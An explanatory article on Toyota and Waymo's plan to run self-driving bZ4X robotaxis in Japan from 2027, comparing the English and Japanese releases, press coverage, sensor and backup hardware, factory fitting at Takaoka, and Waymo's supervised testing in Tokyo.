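# Waymo and Toyota's bZ4X robotaxis in Japan

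## What Toyota and Waymo announced in October 2026

On 30 October 2026, the Japanese carmaker Toyota and the American self-driving company Waymo announced in a joint release that they will begin running self-driving Toyota bZ4X cars in Japan in 2027 to test and validate them (Toyota, 2026; Waymo, 2026). Waymo intends to use the bZ4X, a battery-electric SUV, as a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver once the service is in full operation. The companies also plan to take the car to the United Kingdom and other places where Waymo carries passengers, but say only that this will happen in "the following years".

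Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In September 2026, Waymo reported in *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027 with Nihon Kotsu* that it provided more than half a million trips a week and had driverless service in 15 American cities. Toyota is Japan's largest carmaker. The two companies signed a preliminary agreement in April 2025, when they were still working out how it might lead to products, according to Transport Topics' *Toyota Starts Collaboration on Autonomous Cars With Waymo*. Woven by Toyota, a Toyota Group company, has a smaller part in the release. In *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward*, it describes its strength as connecting advanced technology with the demands of mass production.

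The companies commit more firmly to some plans in the release than to others. Toyota "will build" the cars at its Takaoka plant and fit Waymo's hardware there, and the two companies "will begin" initial operations in 2027. Deployment abroad is only "planned". The companies will "explore" self-driving technology for personally owned Toyotas and, together with Woven by Toyota, ways of using what Waymo learns on the road to make other road users safer. The release describes no role for Woven by Toyota in running the robotaxis and gives no order size or sum of money.

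Toyota supplies the car, while Waymo supplies the taxi service and the Waymo Driver, its name for the sensors and software that do the driving. In the release, Toyota executive vice president Hiroki Nakajima says he expects the technology to reach customers "through Waymo's ride-hailing service".

### Level 4 and its limits

Toyota and Waymo describe the cars as Level 4 on the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses to classify automated driving. The scale runs from 0 (a human does all the driving) to 5 (the system can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could). At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both while the human watches the road the whole time. The higher levels differ most clearly in what happens when conditions turn bad.

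Suppose it starts to snow during a trip in a car whose system can handle rain but not snow. In a Level 2 car, the person in the driver's seat has been supervising the system and takes the wheel. In a Level 3 car, that person may have been looking at something else, and the system alerts them to take over. A Level 4 car finds a safe place and stops without anyone taking over, and the passenger waits or orders another car. A Level 5 car would keep driving through any snow that a human could manage.

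A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive, including places, speeds, hours and weather. In this example, snow is outside the domain. A shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace can be Level 4, and so can a taxi that covers most of a city day and night. A prospective passenger therefore needs to know the domain as well as the level to judge where the car can take them.

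The level also describes what the system is designed to do, and a Level 4 system can run with a trained person at the wheel who watches and can take over. Waymo's cars in Tokyo were running this way in September 2026, with crew from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu in the driver's seat. We therefore cannot tell from the level whether the driver's seat of a bZ4X will be empty in 2027, and Toyota and Waymo do not address this in the release.

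### The English and Japanese wordings

Toyota published the release in both languages on the same day. The two versions together contain four slightly different descriptions of what happens in 2027.

According to the English subtitle, the companies are "to begin scaling fleet of Toyota bZ4X autonomous vehicles in Japan in 2027", which suggests that a working fleet will grow. The body text describes a much earlier stage, in which the companies will "begin initial operations to test and validate an autonomous Toyota bZ4X fleet" and have not yet established that it is ready. Waymo's copy has the same body text and uses the scaling line as its page description, which search engines and link previews often display. Many people will therefore have seen the more ambitious version first, and some will have seen only that version.

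The subtitle of the Japanese version, Toyota's *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), does not mention scaling. It gives 2027 as the year when "operation" of the bZ4X for Waymo's robotaxis starts in Japan. The Japanese noun, *unkō* (運行), is an ordinary word for running buses, trains and other vehicles, and does not specify whether the vehicles carry paying passengers. The body refers to "initial operations including testing and validation" (試験・検証を含む初期運行).

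Testing and validation are the purpose of the operations in the English body, whereas the Japanese body has operations "including" testing and validation. That wording leaves room for other activities, most obviously carrying passengers. Toyota may have wanted to leave that room, or a translator may have smoothed the sentence in one direction or the other. Nothing else in either version settles the question, and the word "including" alone is too little evidence for a passenger launch.

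The English and Japanese versions also differ on the taxi service. The English version describes the partnership as "a major milestone in the expansion of Japan's first fully autonomous ride-hailing service", while the Japanese describes it as a big step towards *bringing about* such a service (実現に向けた). The Japanese is more accurate, because Waymo had no driverless taxi service in Japan to expand. In mid-September the Tokyo test cars still had drivers on board, as News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* noted, and the companies involved were still preparing a commercial launch.

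In both versions, the companies also limit the word "first" to driverless taxi services that use mass-produced cars made in Japan. Even if someone opened a service in Tokyo with imported cars, a later bZ4X service could still be the first with domestic ones.

All four descriptions agree only that some bZ4X cars with Waymo's system will be running in Japan at some point in 2027, at least partly for testing.

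### How the press read it

Several outlets reported more than the release announced. Jiji Press (2026), in *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan*, wrote on the day of the announcement that Toyota "will launch the first driverless taxis in Japan in 2027". This omits the testing, credits Toyota with launching a service that both versions of the release assign to Waymo, and leaves out the qualification about domestic cars attached to "first". Jiji added that Toyota plans to "market" the vehicles in Britain, where, as in Japan, right-hand-drive cars are the norm. Right-hand drive may well help explain why Britain comes next, but the release refers to "deployment" there and does not mention Toyota selling anything.

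The same Jiji story also says Toyota plans to start making passenger cars in 2028 with a self-driving system that uses artificial intelligence Toyota develops itself. That project is separate from the robotaxi.

The headline of News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* also announces a launch, but the article under it, which draws on the broadcaster CBC Television, deserves more weight. According to the article, Toyota said that "the service is scheduled to begin during 2027". The article also reports that the companies have yet to decide where the cars will operate, which is not in the release. The reporters may therefore have had information beyond the published text, and Toyota may have spoken of a service. Or they may have translated *unkō* as "service", which is easy to do. A second-hand English summary of a television item is weak evidence for a launch date when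 the companies' own English text describes testing.

Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, writes that the aim is to bring the first bZ4X cars to Tokyo's streets as a robotaxi fleet by 2027. Tokyo appears only in the dateline of the English release, and the body gives the location as "Japan". Tokyo is still a reasonable guess, since Waymo already drives there.

Other writers stayed closer to the text. Moon (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, kept to testing, in the headline and in the summary alike. A few days later Pappas (2026), in *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ*, presented the car as a platform for future Waymo vehicles. (Toyota now sells the model as the bZ in some countries, so the two names refer to the same car.)

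### What is missing, and the other agreement

The October release does not name a city or a local operating company, and it gives no fleet size, price or date for the first passengers. It also does not mention government approval, although driverless cars need a permit to run on Japanese public roads.

Most of these details are public, but they belong to a different agreement. On 14 September 2026, six weeks before the Toyota announcement, Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO said they had agreed to prepare a commercial driverless service in Tokyo. Waymo said it intended to open the service to public riders in 2027, but that the timing depended on approval from national and local authorities and on finishing its own validation work. The technology writer 石井 (2026), in *自動運転タクシーが2027年いよいよ東京を走る｢Waymo｣日本交通､GOが描く商用化への道*, expected fares to stay as they are now, and 青山 (2026), in *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务*,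 reported that Nihon Kotsu would handle day-to-day operations.

| | October release (Toyota and Waymo) | September agreement (Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | Japan, no city | Tokyo |
| Fleet | No number | An initial fleet, growing to around 100 cars |
| First public riders | No date | 2027, as an intent |
| Fare | Nothing | Same as now, according to 石井 |
| Day-to-day operator | Nothing | Nihon Kotsu, according to 青山 |
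| Government approval | Nothing | A stated condition |
| Car | Toyota bZ4X | No model |

Toyota did not sign the September agreement, and neither Nihon Kotsu nor GO appears in the October release. Some of the coverage nevertheless in effect filled gaps in the middle column with details from the right-hand one. The agreement and the release may well concern the same project, since Waymo is a party to both, both mention 2027, and it would be odd for Waymo to build two unconnected robotaxi operations in Japan at the same time.

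Later reports did not fill the gaps in the October announcement. News On Japan came closest, reporting that the companies would consider the first service areas and operating conditions, which make up an operational design domain, "in the coming months". At the end of October 2026, Toyota and Waymo had announced a car and a year but had not publicly settled where or at what times of day it would drive.

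### Which car will open the Tokyo service

In September, Waymo described "a completely empty, fully autonomous vehicle" arriving for a rider in Tokyo but did not name the model. In October, Toyota and Waymo named the bZ4X but did not say that it would carry the first riders. No later statement from any of the four companies seems to have said whether it will.

Herger lists three alternatives to the bZ4X that Waymo already uses: the Jaguar I-Pace, the Ojai (which the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds) and the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Waymo planned to use the Jaguar when it first announced tests in Tokyo, according to Asia Business Daily's December 2024 report *Google Waymo Robotaxi Enters Japan*.

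The timing makes it more likely that Waymo will open the service with a car it already knows. Test cars have been on Tokyo's public roads since April 2025, or about twenty months by the end of 2026. The bZ4X starts its initial operations some time in 2027. Even if they start in January, Waymo would have less than twelve months to test the new car, satisfy the authorities and carry members of the public before the end of the year. If they start in the autumn, the bZ4X has very little chance of being first. The English word "expansion" also fits this order, with another model opening the service and the Toyotas enlarging it afterwards.

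The bZ4X could still be part of the service from the start. Much of what Waymo's system has learned about Tokyo's streets should carry over to a different car. A Japanese-built Toyota would also make a more welcome debut than an imported Jaguar, for the public and probably for officials. The Japanese text describes a step towards bringing a service about, with testing as only part of the operations, which is consistent with using the bZ4X from the start. A mixed fleet is also possible, since Waymo already runs several models.

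An existing Waymo model seems more likely to carry the first Tokyo riders, with the bZ4X joining later. This is an inference from dates and wording, and a single statement from Waymo could overturn it. If it is right, the Tokyo service could open on time in 2027 even if problems in testing meant the bZ4X was not yet ready for passengers.

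## The bZ4X robotaxi and how it will be built

The robotaxi starts as a bZ4X, a family car sold to the public in Japan. Toyota began taking orders for a revised bZ4X in October 2025. Pappas pointed out that the white car Toyota showed a year later, with Waymo's sensors on the outside, is this revised version. Toyota and Waymo have published hardly any figures for the robotaxi, so the ordinary model is the best guide to its size and range.

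### The ordinary bZ4X

The bZ4X is 4.69 metres long, 1.86 metres wide and 1.65 metres tall, according to Toyota's Japanese specification sheet from January, *トヨタ bZ4X 主要諸元表* (2026). It seats five and weighs about 1,830 to 1,990 kilograms, depending on the version. Its turning radius is 5.6 metres, which will matter in Tokyo's back streets. Sensors on the roof and front wings will make the robotaxi taller and perhaps wider.

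The longer-range versions have a 74.7-kilowatt-hour battery. Toyota raised the number of cells from 96 to 104 in the revision, according to its fact sheet *日本国内登録車 No.1を4ヶ月連続で達成*. A taxi can't earn fares while it charges, which takes about 28 minutes from 10% to 80% on a 150-kilowatt charger, even at minus 10°C, provided the car has warmed the battery first.

In Japan, Toyota rates the front-wheel-drive Z version at 746 kilometres on a charge, the four-wheel-drive Z at 687 and the front-wheel-drive G at 544. The best British figure in Toyota's *bZ4X Press Pack* (2026) is much lower, at 352 miles (566 kilometres). Most of the gap probably comes from the tests, since the Japanese procedure leaves out the fastest motorway driving included in the European one.

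A robotaxi will have a shorter range than any of these figures suggest, because its sensors and computer draw power the whole time, even at red lights. Neither company has published how much power they draw. If they drew one kilowatt and the car averaged 15 km/h in heavy traffic, they would add about 67 watt-hours per kilometre to the 96 the car uses in the city part of the Japanese test, reducing its range by roughly 40%. At 30 km/h they would add half as much per kilometre, so a robotaxi's range depends heavily on traffic speed.

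### What changes for passengers

Waymo and Toyota promise automatic doors, a power liftgate, ambient lighting and generous rear legroom in their joint release. The automatic doors matter most because a driverless car cannot safely set off if a passenger leaves a door open, and there is no driver to shut it. Japanese passengers also expect a taxi door to open for them, because taxi drivers there work the rear door from the front seat. Pappas found the bodywork unchanged from the standard car apart from the sensors, so these are presumably ordinary hinged doors with motors.

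The power liftgate opens and closes the luggage space without a driver's help. The lighting is indirect, according to Toyota's Japanese text, and the two companies say it helps passengers get in and out. They give no measurement for the legroom. Toyota may have moved the rear seat, or it may be describing the legroom the ordinary car already has.

The companies also call the car more accessible, but they do not mention a wheelchair ramp or controls for blind passengers. Waymo (2026) is more specific about the Ojai, an electric van, listing braille, screen-reader compatibility and a handle built into the seat for people who need support getting in or out. Some of these features could carry over to the bZ4X, though neither company has promised this.

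### Cameras, lidar and radar

Waymo's current hardware, the sixth-generation Waymo Driver, has 13 cameras, four lidar units, six radar units and external microphones (Waymo, 2024). The fields of view overlap all around the car and reach up to 500 metres.

**Cameras** record light and colour. They are the only sensors that can distinguish a red signal from a green one, and the best for reading signs and lane markings. They do not measure distance directly, so software has to work it out from the images. They also work poorly in darkness or when facing a low sun.

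**Lidar** measures distance with laser pulses. The unit times each pulse from departure to return, multiplies by the speed of light and halves the result. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has bounced off an object 30 metres away. Millions of these measurements form a three-dimensional picture of the street. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light, but heavy rain and fog scatter the pulses.

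**Radar** does something similar with radio waves, which pass through rain and fog more easily. It also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the waves it reflects. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h raises the echo's frequency by about 7 kilohertz. Radar gives a coarser picture than lidar, and its speed measurement captures only motion directly towards or away from the sensor.

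The microphones pick up sirens, sometimes before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

Overlapping sensors help because a cyclist in dark clothes on a wet night may barely show up on camera but still return a clear lidar or radar signal. None of the sensors can detect anything behind a building, so on a narrow Tokyo street the nearest corner will often limit their view to well under 500 metres.

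The sixth generation has far fewer sensors than the fifth, which Waymo uses on the Jaguar I-PACE. According to Electrek, the number of cameras fell from 29 to 13 and the number of lidar units from five to four, cutting the total number of sensors by 42%. Electrek wrote in its May 2026 article on the Ojai that the number of radar units also fell, but the 42% figure works out only if that number stayed at six. Waymo partly makes up for having fewer cameras by using better ones, with 17-megapixel sensors.

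Toyota and Waymo do not say which generation of Waymo's hardware the bZ4X will use. According to the industry blogger 今泉 (2026), in *【産業調査】トヨタ×Waymo、自動運転bZ4Xを高岡工場で量産へ*, the trade newspaper Nikkan Jidosha Shimbun reported that it will be the sixth. This is very likely right, because Waymo designed the sixth generation for several vehicle models and would have little reason to put older, more expensive hardware in a new car. The exact number of sensors could still differ from other sixth-generation vehicles, since the sensors have to suit the shape of the car. Toyota's pictures show them on the roof, both bumpers, the front wings, the tailgate and the rear spoiler.

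### The computer and its backups

Waymo's onboard computer makes driving decisions within milliseconds, without waiting for a remote data centre. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer with two halves that work "like two independent engines". They normally share the work, but if one fails, the other takes over. Custom chips handle the raw sensor data, and Waymo says they perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second.

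The computer also shares the car's liquid cooling, so it needs pipes as well as power and data cables. These are easier to install before the car is fully assembled.

A robotaxi needs a second way to steer and a second way to brake, each able to work after the first has failed. A second computer is of little use if the steering has broken down. In an ordinary car, a driver who loses power steering can still turn the wheel with more effort, and one who loses brake assistance can still slow the car by pushing hard on the pedal. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to supply that force. It also needs a second power source, because two steering motors on the same circuit would both stop if that circuit failed.

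By definition, a Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe stop itself, so it needs backups. They must last long enough to get the taxi out of traffic, but need not keep it in service all day. 今泉 makes the same general argument about steering, braking, power and communications, and adds that Toyota has not published its design.

| Detail | Status for the bZ4X |
| --- | --- |
| Assembly and hardware fitting at Takaoka | Confirmed by Toyota and Waymo |
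| Automatic doors, power liftgate, interior lighting | Confirmed by Toyota and Waymo |
| Position of the sensors | Visible in Toyota's pictures |
| Sixth-generation Waymo Driver | Press report, likely |
| 13 cameras, 4 lidar, 6 radar | Known from Waymo's general description of the sixth generation |
| Computer in two halves | Known from Waymo's general description of its computer |
| Backup steering, braking and power | Necessary for driverless use, design unpublished |
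| Battery version, range, weight, price | Unpublished |

### Assembly at Takaoka

Toyota and Waymo have said only that the Takaoka plant will handle both the base car and Waymo's hardware, without describing the work further. 今泉 describes what any factory would have to do, which involves much more than attaching sensors.

The plant has to mount each sensor in precisely the right place and then calibrate it, which means measuring exactly where the sensor points. The effect of a small pointing error grows with distance. If a lidar unit points a tenth of a degree to one side and the software does not correct for it, an object 100 metres away appears 17 centimetres from its true position, and one 500 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres off.

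The plant then has to connect the Waymo Driver to the car's own steering, brakes and motor. The connection must carry commands reliably, detect faults and prioritize conflicting commands. Finally, someone has to test the complete car, including every sensor and both halves of the computer. 今泉 notes that this does not describe Toyota's actual process.

The companies say in English that everything will happen "under one roof", but in Japanese they say only that it will happen at the same plant (同工場で). 今泉 sees a move from special vehicles modified after completion to a product with self-driving hardware built in during manufacture. He may be right, but the wording would also allow Toyota to finish an ordinary bZ4X, drive it to another part of Takaoka and fit the hardware there. That would save transport and keep one company in charge, but it would change the work itself much less.

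### How Waymo's other cars get their hardware

Waymo's existing cars typically receive their sensors and computers after leaving the carmaker's factory, as Pappas explains. The fifth-generation hardware went only on the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV that Jaguar no longer makes. The sixth generation went first on the Ojai, and Waymo planned to put it on the Hyundai Ioniq 5 too, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo’s Wild-Looking Chinese Van Is Ready For Prime Time*. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that it was beginning driverless operations with the sixth-generation hardware.

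今泉 reports that Waymo fits out cars at a plant in the Phoenix area of Arizona, which it is expanding towards tens of thousands of vehicles a year. The Ioniq 5 presumably also passes through this plant. A separate plant can evidently handle large numbers too, which weakens the usual contrast between a slow workshop and a fast factory.

In February 2026, Toyota and the Chinese self-driving company Pony.ai began mass production of a different bZ4X robotaxi at a joint-venture plant in Guangzhou. They planned to build more than 1,000 that year, according to the press release in Telematics Wire's *Toyota, Pony.ai begin mass production of bZ4X robotaxis for large-scale deployment* (2026). That car uses Pony.ai's system, so its sensors and software do not carry over to Waymo's car, but some lessons about adding doors, wiring and backups to a bZ4X probably do.

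### What factory fitting could change

The hardware is a large part of the cost. Electrek put Waymo's target for the sixth generation at under $20,000 a car, and installing the hardware where the car is assembled does not lower the price of a lidar unit. The savings would have to come from making one delivery instead of two, not having to remove and refit trim, and installing cables at the right point in assembly. Neither company has published an estimate of these savings. Brackets, test equipment and training cost about the same for a hundred cars as for ten thousand, so factory fitting could be the more expensive method for a small fleet.

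The benefit for quality is easier to believe. If a batch of connectors is faulty, a single plant can trace which cars have them, and the damage can't be blamed on a second company. The drawback is less flexibility. Waymo dropped more than half its cameras from one generation to the next, and a change like that is easier to make in a workshop than on a production line.

Tokyo's robotaxis alone would hardly require a car factory. The September plan was for about 100 cars in the city. Even if all of them were Toyotas, they would equal only about 6% of Toyota's monthly sales target for the bZ4X in Japan, which is 1,700 cars. Fitting the hardware at Takaoka makes much more sense if Waymo expects to buy thousands of cars for use in several countries, as the companies' plans for Britain and other markets suggest.

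### From the April 2025 agreement to a car

Five days before the partnership became public, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said of Waymo on an earnings call, "We can't possibly do it all ourselves," according to Automotive News Europe's *Toyota and Waymo tie-up could reshape the self-driving tech landscape* (2025).

Waymo and Toyota said in their joint statement on the preliminary agreement that they aimed to develop "a new autonomous vehicle platform" and would explore using Waymo's technology in privately owned cars. Woven by Toyota was to join as Toyota's "strategic enabler". Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, spoke of adding Toyota vehicles to the ride-hailing fleet, but nobody named a model.

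Almost a year later there was still no car. At a press event in Tokyo on 27 March 2026, Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, said the companies were "exploring together what we can do". The industry newsletter Road to Autonomy's *Will Tokyo Be Waymo's First Toyota Market?* concluded that they had moved from exploring to designing. Panigrahi's words did not really support that, but the bZ4X announcement seven months later suggests it was a good guess. The newsletter also expected the Tokyo service to start with I-PACEs and replace them with Toyotas over time.

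An adapted bZ4X is more modest than people might have expected from "a new autonomous vehicle platform," but Toyota already knows how to build the car, and repair shops already know how to fix most of it.

### Privately owned Toyotas

The plan for private cars has progressed much less. In April 2025 the companies said they would "explore" it, although they also wrote in the same statement that Waymo "will now begin to incorporate aspects of its technology" into such cars. In October 2026 they said they would "continue to explore". They have not announced a model, year, price or level of automation.

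Herger nevertheless says Toyota is still pursuing a strategy of putting the Waymo Driver into private cars. The companies have said nothing that definite. The 2025 statement covered driver assistance as well as automated driving, so the result could be a Level 2 Toyota with some Waymo software.

A Level 4 car for private owners would be much harder to make practical. A robotaxi can earn back $20,000 of hardware by carrying passengers for much of the day, while a private car is parked most of the time. Depot staff can also clean and recalibrate a robotaxi's sensors. A taxi service can refuse trips outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, but private owners would want to make some of those trips, such as visiting their parents' village in winter.

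Toyota could also rely on its own self-driving AI, which Jiji reports is due in 2028. Herger asks what role this leaves for Woven by Toyota, which he says Toyota originally meant to develop this kind of software. Toyota may want Waymo's technology alongside its own, or as a backup in case its own falls short.

### Why the two companies want the deal

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the company chose Toyota for the safety, reliability and quality of its cars, and that the partnership would help Waymo reach international markets such as Japan. Hiroki Nakajima of Toyota said that safety technology does the most good when it reaches as many people as possible. Both cited Toyota's goal of zero traffic accidents.

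Outside observers have looked for more commercial motives, and supply is the most convincing. Waymo does not make cars, and the I-PACE is out of production. 今泉 counts $16 billion in new equity and $5 billion in borrowing for Waymo during 2026. With that funding and a growing service, Waymo needs carmakers that can deliver, and Road to Autonomy stresses Toyota's capacity and ability to export. The newsletter also suggests that a respected domestic brand could help with Japanese regulators and the public. That is plausible, though Toyota's popularity will not replace the evidence required for vehicle approval.

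Right-hand drive is probably another motive. The person supervising a test car needs a good view of oncoming traffic, and passengers need to get out on the kerb side, although an empty driver's seat can be on either side. A car built for Japan already meets both needs in Britain. Herger expects the bZ4X in London in 2028, but that year is not in the release.

American trade policy is a weaker explanation. eWeek's *Waymo Begins Deploying Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis in the US* reported that the Ojai's base vehicle comes from the Chinese carmaker Geely. The United States put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and in January 2025 it adopted limits on Chinese technology in connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. This gives Waymo good reason to want suppliers outside China, but it already has one in Hyundai, and a car that Toyota builds in Aichi for use in Tokyo or London never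 passes through American customs. The companies mentioned neither tariffs nor Chinese technology in discussing the deal. Trade policy would matter more if Waymo brought the bZ4X to the United States, where imports from Japan also face tariffs.

Toyota's commercial motives have attracted less comment. The bZ4X gives it a fairly cheap way to take part in a business that may or may not become large. Toyota sells cars to a customer that will wear them out quickly, and it can watch the largest American robotaxi company at work without paying for a service of its own. It also isn't relying on Waymo alone, since it works with Pony.ai in China and has its own system due in 2028.

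## Waymo's driving in Tokyo since 2025

Waymo was driving a different car in Tokyo, the Jaguar I-PACE, while the company and Toyota were still working out what to build together. Drivers from Nihon Kotsu first drove the Jaguars manually to map the streets. Later they stayed at the wheel while the Waymo Driver controlled the cars.

### The December 2024 partnership

Waymo, Nihon Kotsu and GO announced their partnership in December 2024. Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip* described a first stage in which the Jaguars would arrive in early 2025, Nihon Kotsu would manage and service them, and its drivers would map central Tokyo. Waymo also wanted to use simulation to test how well its software coped with an unfamiliar environment.

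The name "road trip" was accurate because Waymo was not yet promising a taxi service. *Waymo is sending autonomous vehicles to Japan for first international tests* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that the company had no plans at that point to serve riders in Tokyo. In April 2025, Nicole Gavel, Waymo's head of business development, said only that "we would love to have a business here in Tokyo" in the longer term (Leussink, 2025, *Waymo to Begin Data Collection in Tokyo With Driver-Operated Test Rides*).

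Nihon Kotsu opened a new depot for the cars and sent crew members to Phoenix for training, as Waymo (2025) described in a post on its arrival in Japan. The partners also set up training for the emergency services, according to The Robot Report's *Waymo to begin testing robotaxis on Tokyo public roads* (2025).

### Manual driving from April 2025

Waymo's first drives in Tokyo were scheduled for the week of 14 April 2025. Reuters' *Waymo to begin data collection in Tokyo with driver-operated test rides* (2025) reported a fleet of 25 cars. Waymo does not seem to have given a newer figure, so the fleet may have grown since.

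The cars went to seven wards: Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chuo, Shinagawa and Koto. Together these cover about 140 square kilometres, a little over a fifth of the area of Tokyo's 23 wards. That is slightly less than the 60 square miles (155 square kilometres) that Waymo served in San Antonio in spring 2026, according to Road to Autonomy. But Waymo spoke of mapping "key areas", so its cars may not have covered every street in the seven wards.

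As a car drives down a street, its lidar measures the distance to kerbs, poles and walls many times a second. Software lines up the measurements from repeated passes and removes anything that has moved between them, such as parked vans, which leaves a three-dimensional model of the street. To be usable for driving, the map must also record which lane each signal controls, where cars must stop and which way traffic may go. A car can then work out its position by comparing what its sensors detect with the finished map. This is particularly useful between tall buildings, where satellite signals bounce off the walls and give false positions.

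The cars also collected data on how their Nihon Kotsu drivers drove. When a driver slows for a cyclist or waits at the mouth of an alley, the car can record both the scene and the driver's response. Waymo said it wanted the professional drivers' experience to guide its development work for Japan. Its engineers could then use the maps to build a simulation of Tokyo and adapt the software there before it controlled a car on a real street.

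When the tests began, a news item on Todaii, a site for learners of Japanese, reported that each car had a total of 40 cameras and other sensors, the same number as in Waymo's fifth-generation hardware. If the bZ4X gets the sixth generation, Waymo will have to check that its software recognises cyclists just as well with fewer cameras in different positions.

Gavel said autonomous driving with a person behind the wheel would begin after the initial mapping, but declined to say when. Waymo has not published the standard it used to decide it was ready. At a minimum, it needed up-to-date maps, software that could handle the simulated streets, and crews who could take control quickly.

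### When the Waymo Driver began driving

Waymo has not given an exact date for the move to supervised autonomous driving. Just Auto placed it in April 2025, which is almost certainly wrong, since Waymo described the driving that month as manual. Just Auto most likely misread a remark by Ichiro Kawanabe, the chairman of GO and a director of Nihon Kotsu. He said in March 2026 that Nihon Kotsu drivers had been "operating" Waymo's cars since April 2025, which could also describe manual driving.

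In October 2025, Japan's transport minister, Hiromasa Nakano, took a driverless ride in San Francisco. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) reported the visit and said the company had been "adapting our technology and operations" for Tokyo, but did not mention its system driving there. The system may not have started by then, since a post about the minister's ride would have been a natural place to mention it. It was driving in Tokyo by 31 March 2026. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) refers to autonomous driving there, with Nihon Kotsu crew behind the wheel, as already under way.

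The third clue suggests a slightly earlier start. In September 2026, Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* said that its cars had been driving autonomously under supervision "over the past year". Taken literally, this means that supervised driving began by September 2025. However, in the same announcement, Nihon Kotsu's president used the same phrase for his drivers' work with Waymo, which had begun seventeen months before, so the phrase was probably approximate. The best estimate is that supervised driving started between September 2025 and March 2026, five to eleven months after the first manual drives.

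Manual driving may well have continued alongside it. In the Japanese text of the March post, Kawanabe says crews "are driving" the cars (運転しています) on wide and narrow roads to provide data. Waymo would have reason to continue, because roadworks make maps out of date and any new district needs a map first.

Supervised driving can show how other people respond to the system's driving, which a recording of a human driver cannot. A pedestrian who sees the car hesitate may step into the road, and the driver behind may try to overtake. When the crew member takes over, engineers can also look at what the system was about to do and whether it would have caused a problem, such as a crash, or the crew member was overcautious.

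The next stage is driving with nobody at the wheel, which depends on the government approval and validation work that Waymo mentioned in September. The validation covers both the technology and how the three companies operate the cars together.

### What is hard about Tokyo

Waymo singled out left-hand traffic and Tokyo's density when it announced the partnership. Tokyo was the company's first test of driving on the left, according to the Washington Examiner's *Toyota launches partnership with Waymo over self-driving taxis*. In Japan, a right turn crosses oncoming traffic, while a left turn cuts across cyclists riding along the kerb and pedestrians who often have a green light at the same time. Engineers could mirror their American recordings to prepare for these turns, but the street widths and road users would still be American.

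Much of Waymo's earlier experience came from places where driving is easier than in Tokyo. Vital City's *Tokyo and London are Test-Driving Waymo. New York, Take Notes* contrasts Tokyo with the wide streets, good weather and sparse pedestrians of the American Sun Belt. It treats San Francisco as a partial exception, so Tokyo's driving conditions differ less from San Francisco's than from Phoenix's. Nakano also remarked on how Waymo's car handled pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco.

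Narrow streets are probably the biggest change. Japanese building law generally requires a street at least four metres wide in front of a new house, and many older streets are narrower. Two cars as wide as a bZ4X take up 3.72 metres without their mirrors. On a four-metre street, that leaves 28 centimetres for the mirrors and the gaps between and beside the cars, so one car has to wait in a wider spot or reverse. Utility poles take up more of the space. Many of these streets have no raised pavement, and people walk behind a painted line or in the road.

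Human drivers settle who goes first by moving the car slightly, flashing their headlights or waving. A driverless car has to recognize these signals and show what it will do next without a driver to gesture.

Crowds require a different kind of judgement. At the crossing outside Shibuya station, the signals stop all the cars while pedestrians walk in every direction, so the car mostly has to wait. A shopping street where people wander across the road all evening is harder, because a car that waits for a completely clear path may never move, and one that pushes forward frightens people. Vital City asks a similar question about New York: whether rule-bound Waymos would sit behind a double-parked car "for eternity".

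Cyclists are difficult to predict because Japanese law treats a bicycle as a vehicle that normally belongs on the road but allows it on many pavements. A rider may leave the pavement to get round pedestrians and appear in front of a car with little warning. Hawkins's *Waymo readies autonomous cars for first international tests in Japan* highlights this mix of pedestrians, cyclists and traffic, along with Tokyo's tight, winding roads.

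Japanese road signs and signals differ from American ones. A Japanese stop sign is a red triangle pointing downwards, shaped like an American yield sign. In most of the United States, a car may turn right at a red light after stopping. The Japanese equivalent, turning left on red, is illegal unless a sign or a green arrow allows it. Small plates under some signs limit them to certain hours, so a street that is open at noon may be closed to cars while children walk to school.

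Waymo and its partners have said little about how the cars handle particular situations. Kawanabe mentioned everything from wide main roads to narrow local streets. In September 2026, Waymo wrote that its cars were "confidently navigating narrow neighborhood roads and safely maneuvering through dense crowds". It did not name a street, describe a difficult encounter or say how often the crew had to help. The statement indicates which conditions Waymo has been practising in, but "confidently" and "safely" are Waymo's own assessments, and it has a commercial interest in the service.

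### What Waymo told reporters in 2026

On 27 March 2026, Waymo's Saswat Panigrahi talked about Toyota at a briefing for journalists who cover car technology. Kawanabe and Gavel also spoke. The main news about Tokyo was that supervised autonomous driving had begun.

Waymo described an "end-to-end" approach, which generally means training one system to go from sensor data to a driving decision, instead of writing separate programs for each step. Waymo combines this with a separate safety check before the car makes a move. A system that learns from examples needs Japanese examples to learn Japanese driving habits, which helps explain why Waymo wanted Nihon Kotsu's crews to drive so much.

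The figures at the briefing came from America, including more than 300 million kilometres of driving. The reported improvement in safety performance there is 93% in Waymo's English text and 92% in its Japanese text.

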